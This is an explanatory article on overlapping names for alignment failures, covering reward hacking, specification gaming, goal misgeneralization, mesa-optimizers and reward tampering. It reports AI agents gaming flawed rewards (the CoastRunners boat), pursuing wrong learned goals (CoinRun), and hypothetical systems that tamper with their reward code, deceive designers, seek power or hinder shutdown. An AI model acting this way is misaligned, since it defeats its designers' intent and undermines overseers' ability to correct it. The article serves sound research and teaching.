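# Overlapping names for the same AI alignment failures: inner misalignment, goal misgeneralization, specification gaming and reward hacking

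## Two kinds of failure and two kinds of naming problem

AI alignment is the branch of AI research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Much of its literature deals with systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, and researchers usually distinguish two ways this happens. In the first, which they call "reward hacking", "specification gaming" or "outer misalignment", the designers train the system on a faulty statement of what they want. In the second, which they call "inner misalignment", "objective robustness failure" or "goal misgeneralization", the statement is sound but the system learns some other goal anyway. Researchers disagree about whether the names in each group are synonyms, and some doubt that anyone can separate the two groups.

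### How training on a reward works

Most of the standard examples come from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation (such as the screen of a video game), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The rule that turns its observations into actions is its policy. In current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly changes these parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. This process depends only on the reward, not on what the designers meant by it, so if they want a boat that wins races, they have to find a number that goes up when the boat races well.

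Such a number is nearly always a proxy, a quantity or feature that tracks the intended goal in some situations but not in others. Proxies also occur outside reinforcement learning. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, an introduction for lay readers from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gives an example from language models, in which developers train a model to predict the next word of a text but want it to respond sensibly to any prompt. Next-word prediction has turned out to be a "powerful, though far from perfect, proxy" for sensible responses.

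*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes training in more general terms. Let *f*(θ) be the function a system computes with parameter values θ. In reinforcement learning, its inputs are observations and its outputs are actions. A scoring function *s* rates *f*(θ) on the training data, and the training procedure looks for values of θ that score well. Suppose two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on the training data but behave differently on data the system meets later. The score cannot distinguish between them, so which one the designers get depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leaning towards some solutions over others) and partly on luck, such as the parameters' random starting values.

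The risk is greater under distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets later. Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an AI system learns to organise Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she nearly always meets her friends in restaurants. The rules "arrange what Alice prefers" and "book a restaurant" therefore score equally well in training. Once the pandemic starts, Alice would rather have video calls, but a system that had learned the restaurant rule would keep booking tables, possibly despite having accurate information about what she prefers. Every training run has background conditions that never vary, so the system's behaviour may depend on them without anyone noticing. Shah and colleagues mention the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in rich countries.

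### The boat and the coin

The standard example of a flawed objective comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. It involves CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for getting around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal aim of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

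The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players. The training therefore succeeded by the only measure it used. Distribution shift did not cause this behavior, because the agent went in circles in the same game it had trained on. Clark and Amodei blamed the difficulty of specifying exactly what an agent should do, which leads designers to settle for "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

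DeepMind (2020) instead describes the boat's points as a shaping reward, a bonus that designers add for steps toward a goal because the goal itself is reached too rarely to learn from. Such bonuses can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, a potential-based bonus rewards the change in some fixed measure of progress, so a boat that loops back to its starting point gains nothing from the loop, whereas CoastRunners awarded points on every lap. In OpenAI's first-hand account, the points were the game's own score rather than an added bonus, and the mistake was trusting that score. The difference does not matter much for classifying the failure, because in both accounts the researchers trained on a number that did not match how well the boat raced.

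Clark and Amodei suggested several fixes. An agent could learn from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the course, or people could grade its attempts. It might also infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games. They warned that if driving off the road brings only a small penalty in all the racing games used for training, the agent may wrongly infer that the penalty is also small in a new setting where the stakes are higher. This is close to the second kind of failure, because the agent learned something that fit the training games but failed outside them, rather than being given the wrong reward by a designer.

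The standard example of the second kind, a wrong goal learned from correct rewards, is an agent trained on a platform game called CoinRun. Researchers rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the training levels. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it and competently continued to the end of the level.

### Three objectives

Researchers had begun sorting failures by their origin before either group of names settled. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) classified accidents partly by whether they began with a wrong objective function, and treated distribution shift as a separate problem. The scheme that later writers most often use to classify the boat and the coin examples comes from Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in September 2018 in the first post of the laboratory's safety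 research blog. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced the post and described it as dividing the field into specification, robustness and assurance.

As Shah and colleagues restate it, the scheme has three objectives. The ideal objective, or "wishes", is a hypothetical one that describes the good behaviour the designers have in mind. The design objective, or "blueprint", is the one the designers use to build the system, which for the boat is the score. The revealed objective, or "behaviour", is the one that best describes what the system actually does.

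| | CoastRunners boat | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | Finish the race quickly, ahead of the others | Reach the coin |
| Design objective | Score points by hitting targets | Reach the coin |
| Revealed objective | Hit the same three targets again and again | Reach the end of the level |
| Where the mismatch lies | Between ideal and design | Between design and revealed |

Shah and colleagues write that a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives leads to "outer misalignment or specification gaming", while one between the design and revealed objectives leads to "inner misalignment or goal misgeneralization". They also distinguish the two by the feedback the agent receives. The boat's feedback was incorrect because it gave the highest score to behaviour nobody wanted. The coin agent's feedback was correct but left open which of several goals the agent should learn.

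The revealed objective is only an observer's description. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system if its behaviour in some setting amounts to performing a task well. They don't require the system to represent the goal internally or desire to reach it. A system therefore need not have a single, fixed revealed objective. On the original levels, the coin agent's behaviour fitted "reach the coin" and "reach the end" equally well, and only its behaviour on the altered levels gave evidence against "reach the coin". A system can therefore also fail without revealing any objective. If an agent merely gets stuck or acts at random in a new situation, it has lost its competence, and neither group of names applies.

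The boat and the coin are easy to place because in each case a program computed the reward and anyone could look up what it rewarded. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, is harder to place. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without being caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues guess that the training included few harmful requests, so "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. That would be a mismatch between design and revealed objectives. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness. If they would have preferred the harmful answer, the feedback itself was at fault and the mismatch lies one step earlier. One of InstructGPT's developers thought the raters had probably been inconsistent on such questions. Shah and colleagues leave the case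 undecided, and the model's answer alone can't settle which name is right because it is the same under both explanations.

### Two fallacies about names

Psychologists have argued about duplicate vocabulary for over a century and have named two mistakes it invites. The jangle fallacy is treating one thing as two because it has two names, such as assuming that zucchini and courgettes are different vegetables. The jingle fallacy is treating two things as one because they share a name, such as assuming that a Londoner and a Texan who both love "football" love the same sport. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces the jingle fallacy to Edward Thorndike's 1904 work on mental measurement and the jangle fallacy to Truman Kelley in 1927, who used "intelligence" and "achievement" as his example.

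These mistakes are harder to spot in research than in the supermarket. Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, compares two questionnaires about working life. The one for "work passion" includes the statement "My work is a passion for me", and the one for "love of one's job" has people rate whether their work is more than a job to them, that is, a passion. It is hard to see two different phenomena here. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, illustrate the jingle fallacy with two personality scales that are both called "orderliness". One contains the item "I do unexpected things" and the other "I can never find anything", which suggests that the first measures spontaneity and only the second measures order.

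Critics accuse alignment vocabulary of both jangling and jingling. The charge of jangling is more obvious. If "inner misalignment" and "goal misgeneralization" both name the mismatch in the coin case, as the "or" in Shah and colleagues' sentence suggests, then one of them is redundant. But "inner misalignment" is also open to a charge of jingling, because some writers reserve it for mesa-optimizers, trained models that themselves search for actions which score well on an internal objective. Shah and colleagues count a misaligned model of this kind as one type of goal misgeneralization, so on the strict usage the two terms do not cover the same failures, and a reader who meets "inner misalignment" in two papers may be reading about two different things. "Reward hacking" has a similar problem. It used to mean earning high training reward by unintended behaviour, and many people now use it for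 any cheating on a task, whether or not a flawed reward caused it.

Merging two names removes a jangle if they refer to one phenomenon, but creates a jingle if they refer to two. Hartman thinks that organizational psychologists have worried too much about redundancy, partly because statistical tests detect it fairly easily, and that this worry pushes them to consolidate terms they ought to clarify. Wulff and Mata, who are much more in favor of reducing the number of terms, still allow that different terms may serve different and legitimate purposes. Unlike these psychologists, alignment researchers have no large stock of questionnaire data for checking whether two supposed phenomena vary together, so they mostly have to compare definitions and apply each one to the same examples.

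The main dispute is about whether the names within each group pick out the same failures, and whether any definition that distinguishes the boat example from the coin example still works on less tidy cases. Another dispute is about which field had the theory first. Economists have long studied what happens when people are paid by an imperfect measure of their work, and control engineers have studied what happens when a controller relies on a faulty model of the system it steers. If one of these fields already had the theory, the duplication extends well beyond alignment. A further question is whether duplication does any harm. The psychologist Jack Block thought so in 1995, in a passage that Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020) reprints. He held that both fallacies waste scientific time, one because it "suggests agreements that do not exist" and the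 other through "useless redundancies", which he attributed in part to ignorance of a field's own history. However, he was writing about personality research, and only evidence from alignment research can show whether its researchers waste time in a similar way.

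## From inner misalignment to goal misgeneralization: names for a wrong goal learned in training

The names for a wrong goal learned in training begin with an analogy to evolution. *Optimization daemons*, a page on Arbital, a reference website that covered AI safety, describes how natural selection favoured DNA that copied itself well, until in one case the DNA built brains that could plan for themselves. The goals of those brains at first went along with reproduction, but once the brains began to create and share ideas, their abilities grew quickly and their goals stopped tracking reproduction reliably. The page calls an optimizer that arises from heavy optimization of some other system a "daemon" of that system, and by this definition humans are daemons of natural selection.

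The wiki entry *Optimization daemons* on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of alignment, dates the Arbital page to "probably" 2016. It also points to a similar idea in a message Wei Dai wrote on 31 December 2003. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) traces the public discussion back to at least 2016, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and lists other names from those years, including "subsystem reasoning" and "inner optimizers".

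A daemon need not have the wrong goal. Arbital uses the word for any optimizer that arises under such pressure, "especially" one that is powerful or misaligned with the system it came from, so it names a kind of system rather than a kind of failure. In the page's AI example, an artificial general intelligence (an AI with broad abilities) does the optimizing, rather than the training procedure as in CoinRun. It heavily optimizes one of its own internal systems, and a daemon whose goal had previously correlated with the amount of available memory takes over.

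### Mesa-optimizers and inner alignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, hoped to replace the word "daemon", which they thought potentially misleading and anthropomorphic. Their replacement term depends on a strict definition of an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search for ways to do so, as the person who designed it did. Whether a neural network is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so observing its behaviour is not enough to tell.

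Training searches through possible parameter values, so Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, the network is a mesa-optimizer and its criterion is the mesa-objective. They chose "mesa", which they gloss as Greek for "below", as the counterpart of "meta". Programmers choose only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between these two objectives, and the outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended.

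Hubinger and colleagues give the toy example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An alternative objective, which gives 1 for reaching anything red, produces identical scores on the training mazes. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, in which case they call it "robustly aligned". It may instead competently seek out the red objects, in which case they call it "pseudo-aligned". It may also fail to do anything useful.

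Inner misalignment in this strict sense requires internal search but not distribution shift. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a mesa-optimizer could also have the wrong objective early in training, before it agrees with the base objective even on the training data. They wrote in 2019 that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and they argued from theory, without a trained network as an example.

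The red-door story, though, works just as well without search. A network that had only learned reflexes for approaching red things would make the same mistake in the same maze. Hubinger and colleagues also described the danger in terms of behaviour, writing that a system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". Two usages of "inner misalignment" therefore go back to the same paper. Many readers took the quoted phrase as the term's meaning, while others, including Hubinger, kept the term for mesa-optimizers.

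The wider idea already had a name before 2019. As Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, Jan Leike and others described a "reward-result gap" in 2018, between the reward a system trains on and the reward its behaviour seems to pursue. A misaligned mesa-optimizer is one cause of such a gap. "Mesa-optimizer" later replaced "daemon", much as critics of the older word had hoped. LessWrong's wiki entry *mesa optimization* lists "Inner Optimizer" and "Optimization Daemons" as earlier names for the concept, and its warning about general AI repeats the wording of the older entry with "mesa-optimizers" in place of "daemons". This substitution is reasonable for a wiki, but it treats the two terms as synonyms, although the inventors of "mesa-optimizer" had given it a stricter definition.

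### Robustness in two dimensions

The same collaboration produced a second framing that was not included in the long report. Mikulik (2019) published it that August in a short note, *2-D Robustness*. Robustness usually means one quantity, how well a system keeps working in situations unlike its training. *2-D Robustness* splits it along two axes, "something like 'capabilities' and 'alignment'". A system that breaks in a new situation has failed on the capability axis, while one that competently achieves some other objective has failed on the alignment axis. The alignment failure is generally more dangerous, since a capable enough system might, for instance, hinder attempts to shut it down. More robustness is therefore not always better, and designers might prefer that some systems become totally confused rather than competently pursue the wrong objective.

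Mikulik still wrote about mesa-optimizers, but the two axes describe only what a system does after a shift, so they apply whether or not it contains a mesa-optimizer. Mikulik admitted there was no obvious way to measure them. One reader proposed inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour in the new situation, training a new system to do equally well on that reward, and counting the training steps this took. The original system would count as more capable if matching it took more steps, whether or not its goal was the right one.

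In November 2020 Hubinger turned these ideas into a set of linked definitions. Most of them use the behavioural objective, a notion from the 2019 paper. It is the objective that a system appears to pursue, or more formally the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. (Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out a reward function from behaviour.) Hubinger's definitions are roughly as follows:

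- A system is impact aligned if it takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic.
- It is intent aligned if perfect pursuit of its behavioural objective would be impact aligned.
- It has objective robustness if perfect pursuit of its behavioural objective would do nothing bad by the standard of the base objective.
- It has capability robustness if it performs well on its behavioural objective even outside the training distribution.
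- A mesa-optimizer is inner aligned if perfect pursuit of its mesa-objective would do nothing bad by the standard of the base objective.
- An objective is outer aligned if every model that performed optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, would be intent aligned.

Three implications connect them:

1. Inner alignment → objective robustness.
2. Outer alignment and objective robustness → intent alignment.
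3. Intent alignment and capability robustness → impact alignment.

The first implication holds because a mesa-optimizer chooses its actions by its mesa-objective. An observer who inferred the system's goal from those actions should arrive at the same objective, so if the mesa-objective is in line with the base objective, the behavioural objective is too. If the system is also outer aligned, the base objective captures what people want, so the system's apparent goal does too, which is intent alignment. The system may still make mistakes, so the third implication also requires competence to rule them out.

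An agent can have objective robustness without being inner aligned, because objective robustness does not require a mesa-optimizer. A CoinRun agent could learn many reflexes that together take it to the coin wherever the coin is. Its apparent goal would match the reward everywhere, so it would have objective robustness, but it would run no search and have no mesa-objective, so it could not be inner aligned under the definition. An agent that competently runs past the coin has an objective robustness failure however it works inside, but an inner alignment failure only if it runs a search that uses the wrong objective. Hubinger therefore treated inner alignment as one way of achieving objective robustness, and reserved "objective robustness failure" for cases in which capabilities generalize but the objective does not.

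The weak point in this scheme is the behavioural objective. Suppose an agent gets stuck in a corner of every new maze. If the inference method assumes that the agent acts optimally, it will recover an objective for which getting stuck in corners is optimal. The agent would then count as having perfect capability robustness and a strange goal. Hubinger and colleagues had already conceded in 2019 that even a bottle cap has a trivial behavioural objective of this kind, which is to behave like a bottle cap. If the inference method instead allows for mistakes, someone has to decide which actions are mistakes and which reveal an odd preference.

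This worry came up in the comments under *2-D Robustness*, where one reader asked for any capability failure that is not also an objective failure. Another reader gave the example of robots that plan by search. In a new environment, these robots often do badly on a reward function that their programmers wrote by hand, because maximizing it is too hard for the search algorithm. This reader granted that one can always construct some other reward for which the robot's bad plan is optimal, but said that people can often tell incompetence from a wrong goal in practice, for example by fine-tuning the system or changing its prompt. The distinction between the two axes then depends on a practical test, although the chain of implications suggests a principled division.

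### One project under two names

The first experiments on the coin problem appeared under Hubinger's broader term, "objective robustness". In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 workshop abstract, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey wrote that objective robustness failures occur when an agent "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong objective" ("out-of-distribution" means in situations unlike those in training). The 2022 paper opens with nearly the same sentence, but replaces "objective robustness failures" with "goal misgeneralization" and "the wrong objective" with "the wrong goal".

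In the conference proceedings, Langosco and colleagues mention that an earlier public version used the old term, "objective robustness failure", but give no reason for the change. In a later revision, they explain that they took the new name from Shah and colleagues because readers might confuse the old one with reward misspecification, and because one phenomenon did not need two names. They also thank Rohin Shah for proposing "goal misgeneralization". The confusion is plausible because "objective" in machine learning usually means the function that the programmers train on. A newcomer could easily think the old term meant a flaw in that function, when the point of the coin experiment is that the function had no flaw. "Goal" is also ambiguous, since in reinforcement learning it can mean a particular state for the agent to reach, and Langosco and colleagues needed a footnote to exclude that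 reading.

The researchers had another reason to avoid the term "inner misalignment". Many readers associated it with mesa-optimization, and the researchers did not want their results mistaken for the first demonstration of a mesa-optimizer, which the paper disclaims having shown. They wanted a term that stressed the link with other failures to generalize and did not depend on a notion of optimization, though they grant that the two terms may become equivalent under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization.

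The experiments were first proposed under other names. One of the mazes implements an idea that Hubinger proposed in September 2019 as an empirical investigation of "inner alignment". In a post the same month, Matthew Barnett proposed the keys-and-chests game as a simple environment for showing "mesa misalignment". Within about three years, the keys-and-chests test was relabelled from "mesa misalignment" to "objective robustness failure" and then to "goal misgeneralization". The first change reflects a real difference in the researchers' claims, since an agent's behaviour in a maze cannot show that it contains a search, while the second only replaced a word that could mislead.

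### What the agents learned

All the games come from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style environments that generates new levels automatically, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for touching the coin. In the test levels, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin from the right-hand end to a random accessible place, and the agent mostly ignored it. In each experiment, the pattern held across ten training runs with different random seeds.

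The effect depended heavily on how consistently the training levels placed the coin at the far wall. When the researchers placed it at random in just 2 percent of levels, agents pursued the coin much more reliably, and further randomization helped more. The same correct reward function thus produced different goals depending on whether the levels gave the agent any reason to tell the coin from the far wall. General variety wasn't enough, because the levels already varied in layout, obstacles and enemies, and the coin's position also had to vary to separate the two goals.

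The CoinRun agent may have learned more than one wrong goal. Its training method uses an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates on 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, while the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The critic therefore seemed to value reaching the end wall. To see whether the actor had learned the same thing, the researchers made the wall permeable. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or turned back, but this one went through the wall and kept going right in all 114 trials. Its behavior fits the goal of moving right, which differs from both the critic's apparent goal and the intended goal of getting the coin.

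In the first maze experiment, the agent earned its reward by reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. The researchers then varied how far from the corner the cheese could be during training. Agents did better as this region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Training can therefore leave an agent following a proxy, such as the corner, even when that proxy doesn't perfectly predict where the reward is during training.

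In a second maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place, then tested in a maze with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, leaving aside those where it had to cross the red line to get there. It had generalized by colour rather than by shape. Langosco and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. The training reward was for an object that was both yellow and a line, so it doesn't determine how to score an object that is only one of these. Which choice was wrong depends on what the designers intended, so this case is less clear than the coin, where the reward function still rewards the right behaviour.

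The keys-and-chests environment tests a different sort of proxy, one that is a means to the reward. The agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting all of them made sense. In the test levels there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and brought no further reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys shown in its own inventory at the edge of the screen.

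### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

To define the failure formally, Langosco and colleagues had to say when behaviour counts as pursuit of a goal. They borrowed a method from Laurent Orseau and others that compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what a system did. One explanation treats the system as an agent that pursues some reward function *R*. The other treats it as a "device", which follows some fixed policy *d* without a goal. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability, averaged over all the candidate rewards or policies:

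*p*_agt(τ) = Σ_*R* *p*_agt(τ | *R*) η_agt(*R*)

*p*_dev(τ) = Σ_*d* *p*_dev(τ | *d*) η_dev(*d*)

The η terms are prior weights for how plausible each reward function or policy is before anyone looks at the behaviour. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and *p*_agt(τ) is greater than *p*_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. That is, the system scores badly on the intended reward, but a goal explains its behaviour better than a mere routine would.

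The researchers tested the method on a small grid where the task was to reach a goal square. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when the policy reliably walked to the square where the goal used to be. A policy that had memorized one path and acted at random elsewhere scored only 0.07. The policy that always found the goal also scored 0.9999, which is correct because it is goal-directed too. Only its high reward distinguishes it from the misgeneralizing policy. The method works on the grid because one can list every possible goal square. It quickly becomes intractable in a large environment, and choosing sensible prior weights over all possible goals is hard in any environment. In the Procgen games, Langosco and colleagues judged goal-directedness by looking at the behaviour.

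Shah and colleagues took a different route, which avoids both reinforcement learning and the assumptions about internal structure in the 2019 paper. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning might consist of a better prompt or a little extra training. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already performs the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the test setting:

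- the model has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with that goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Extending goal misgeneralization beyond reinforcement learning brings in examples from language models such as Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher a prompt with ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. It behaved correctly on new expressions with one or three unknowns. When an expression had no unknowns, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?", before giving the answer. The "training" was entirely in the prompt, with no reward and no change to the model's parameters.

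The first condition is the more substantial difference. For Langosco and colleagues, an agent that competently does the wrong thing and earns little reward has misgeneralized its goal, whether or not it could have done the right thing. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure if the agent could not have done the right thing. Suppose a CoinRun agent had learned to run and jump but not to distinguish a coin from the background, and teaching it to do so would take as long as the original training. This agent would meet the older definition but not the newer one. The restriction seems sensible, because a wrong goal is a poor explanation of why a system did not do what it had no means of doing. But it makes the label depend on what counts as quick tuning, and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

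Both definitions exclude systems that simply stop working. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When paired with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe that reward. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Only following the wrong bot is goal misgeneralization. It was also the worse outcome, since an agent that did nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1.

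The following table compares what each name requires inside the system (second column) and whether the failure has to show up under distribution shift (third column).

| Name | Must the system itself be an optimizer? | Must the situation be new? | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization daemon | Yes | No | It arose from heavy optimization of another system; its goal may be right or wrong |
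| Inner misalignment, strict sense | Yes | No | Its internal objective differs from the training objective |
| Objective robustness failure | No | Yes, in the 2021 abstract | It stays competent but pursues the wrong objective |
| Goal misgeneralization, reinforcement learning definition | No | Yes | It earns low reward, and a goal explains its behaviour better than a routine does |
| Goal misgeneralization, general definition | No | Usually | It could quickly learn to achieve the intended goal |

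On these definitions, strict inner misalignment and goal misgeneralization overlap, but some cases of strict inner misalignment are not goal misgeneralization. A mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective might deceive its designers or seek power in the same situations it was trained on. Langosco and colleagues point out that this behaviour would not count as goal misgeneralization, because the definition requires new situations.

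### Model splintering

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong introduced a related idea, "model splintering". *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes it as occurring when conditions change so much that concepts which used to be valid no longer are. For the coin agent, "reaching the coin" and "reaching the end" were one concept until the coin moved. The idea is broader than goal misgeneralization because it also covers human concepts. "Honour", for example, has broken up over time into several narrower ideas, so an instruction to reward honourable conduct would be unclear even to the person who gave it. That is not goal misgeneralization, because nobody has learned a wrong goal from correct feedback. The remedy is to extend a concept safely beyond the situations in which a system learned it. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), a primer by Franklin, Gorman, Ashton and Armstrong, calls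 this "concept extrapolation", or "value extrapolation" when the concept is a value, a preference or a reward function.

Armstrong and colleagues applied this vocabulary to CoinRun. They trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on levels with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, compared with 55.50 percent for a simple policy that just kept moving or jumping right. The researchers thought the small difference plausibly came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When they watched the agent, it did not seek out the coin.

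Their own method, a proprietary algorithm, used unrewarded images from the new levels to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand side and one for getting the coin. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42 percent of levels. When a person picked the correct candidate and the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps, the figure rose to 71.70 percent. Since 100,000 steps is very few compared with 200 million, this suggests that an agent that has learned to run through these levels can, at least some of the time, quickly learn to collect the coin too. The coin case would then also meet the stricter definition, which includes the condition that Shah and colleagues added.

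In the same paper, Armstrong and colleagues present model splintering as a source of distribution shift and goal misgeneralization as a failure that follows from it. They add that the mismatch between the objective an agent pursues and the one it was trained on is "also called an *inner alignment problem*", citing the 2019 paper. The 2019 paper had required that the agent search for actions that score well on an internal objective, and nothing in Armstrong and colleagues' experiment shows that their agent does this.

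## From reward hacking to specification gaming: names for exploiting a flawed objective

The earliest names for exploiting a flawed objective referred to an extreme case, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. This is usually called "wireheading" and compared to a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains and let the rats press a button to stimulate them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) reports that the rats quickly became addicted and even forgot to eat and sleep. In AI the problem goes back at least to Omohundro (2008), whom *AIXIjs* (2017) cites when presenting a small software demonstration of it. An agent moves around a grid in which one tile lets it alter its own sensors, so that every later reward reads as roughly 10¹⁶. Nothing else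 on the grid gives nearly as much reward, so an agent that only maximizes the number it receives should head for that tile.

"Reward hacking" started out as another name for wireheading. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) lists it as a synonym, citing a 2005 book by co-author Marcus Hutter, along with "self-delusion", from Ring and Orseau in 2011. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added "perverse instantiation", for an AI that meets the literal criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. This phrase is broader because the goal need not be a reward signal, and the AI need not have learned it by training.

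### Reward hacking becomes the general term

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues widened the meaning of "reward hacking" to include any solution that is valid in some literal sense but defeats the designer's purpose. They imagined an office-cleaning robot that could do this without tampering with its reward signal. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it can disable its vision. If it earns reward for cleaning up messes, it can make more of them to clean.

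Amodei and colleagues listed wireheading as one of six ways reward hacking could arise. It is possible because any reward, even the score in a board game, has to be computed somewhere physical that an agent might reach. Second, agents often have only a partial view of what they are supposed to achieve, as with the robot that closes its eyes. Third, complicated systems have more bugs to exploit. Fourth, a neural network that has learned an abstract concept can be fooled about it. Fifth, a measure may track success only until an agent optimizes it hard. If a designer notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and rewards it for using bleach, the robot might pour bleach down the drain. Sixth, some measures reinforce themselves, as when a program shows popular advertisements in larger type and so makes them more popular. Amodei and colleagues gave this list partly to answer the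 suggestion that each case is just one designer's mistake. They thought that if the mistakes have general causes, those causes are a proper subject for research.

A year later Everitt and colleagues accepted the wider range of cases but described them from the side of the agent's information. If Ṙ(s) is the true reward in state s, the agent observes

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)),

where C_s is whatever corruption affects the reward in that state. On the circular path that the CoastRunners boat found, the true reward is 0 and the observed reward is high. The same equation describes a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and an agent that hijacks its reward channel. "Reward corruption" is therefore a name for a defect in the data, which may be there before any agent takes advantage of it.

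If nothing limits how rewards may be corrupted, an agent cannot work around the corruption. The robot's observations are also consistent with the shower reward being right and the reward for baking cakes being wrong. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing each possible world with a mirror world. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every true reward r becomes 1 − r in the mirror world. A different corruption there makes the observed rewards the same, so the agent cannot tell the two worlds apart. Over t steps, its expected true rewards in the two worlds always add up to t, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. The agent needs another source of information, such as a set of states in which the designers have made sure the reward is correct.

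### Tampering with the reward

The wider meaning covered both the boat and the hijacker, and researchers soon wanted to separate them again. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and others, treats "reward corruption" as a synonym of "reward hacking" and divides it into "reward gaming" and "reward tampering". In reward gaming, the agent exploits a reward function that mistakenly gives a high reward to unwanted behaviour. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, such as the human feedback, the observations that the reward depends on, the code, or the machine register that holds the reward value. The boat was gaming its reward, but rewriting the scoreboard would have been tampering. In principle, a better reward function solves gaming, but an agent that tampers can bypass or replace that function too.

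Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper covers only tampering and explicitly leaves out gaming. They distinguish tampering with the reward function itself from tampering with the information it receives about the world. In one of their hypothetical examples of the first kind, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update, containing a reward function that always returns the maximum reward. They also count wireheading as tampering with the reward function.

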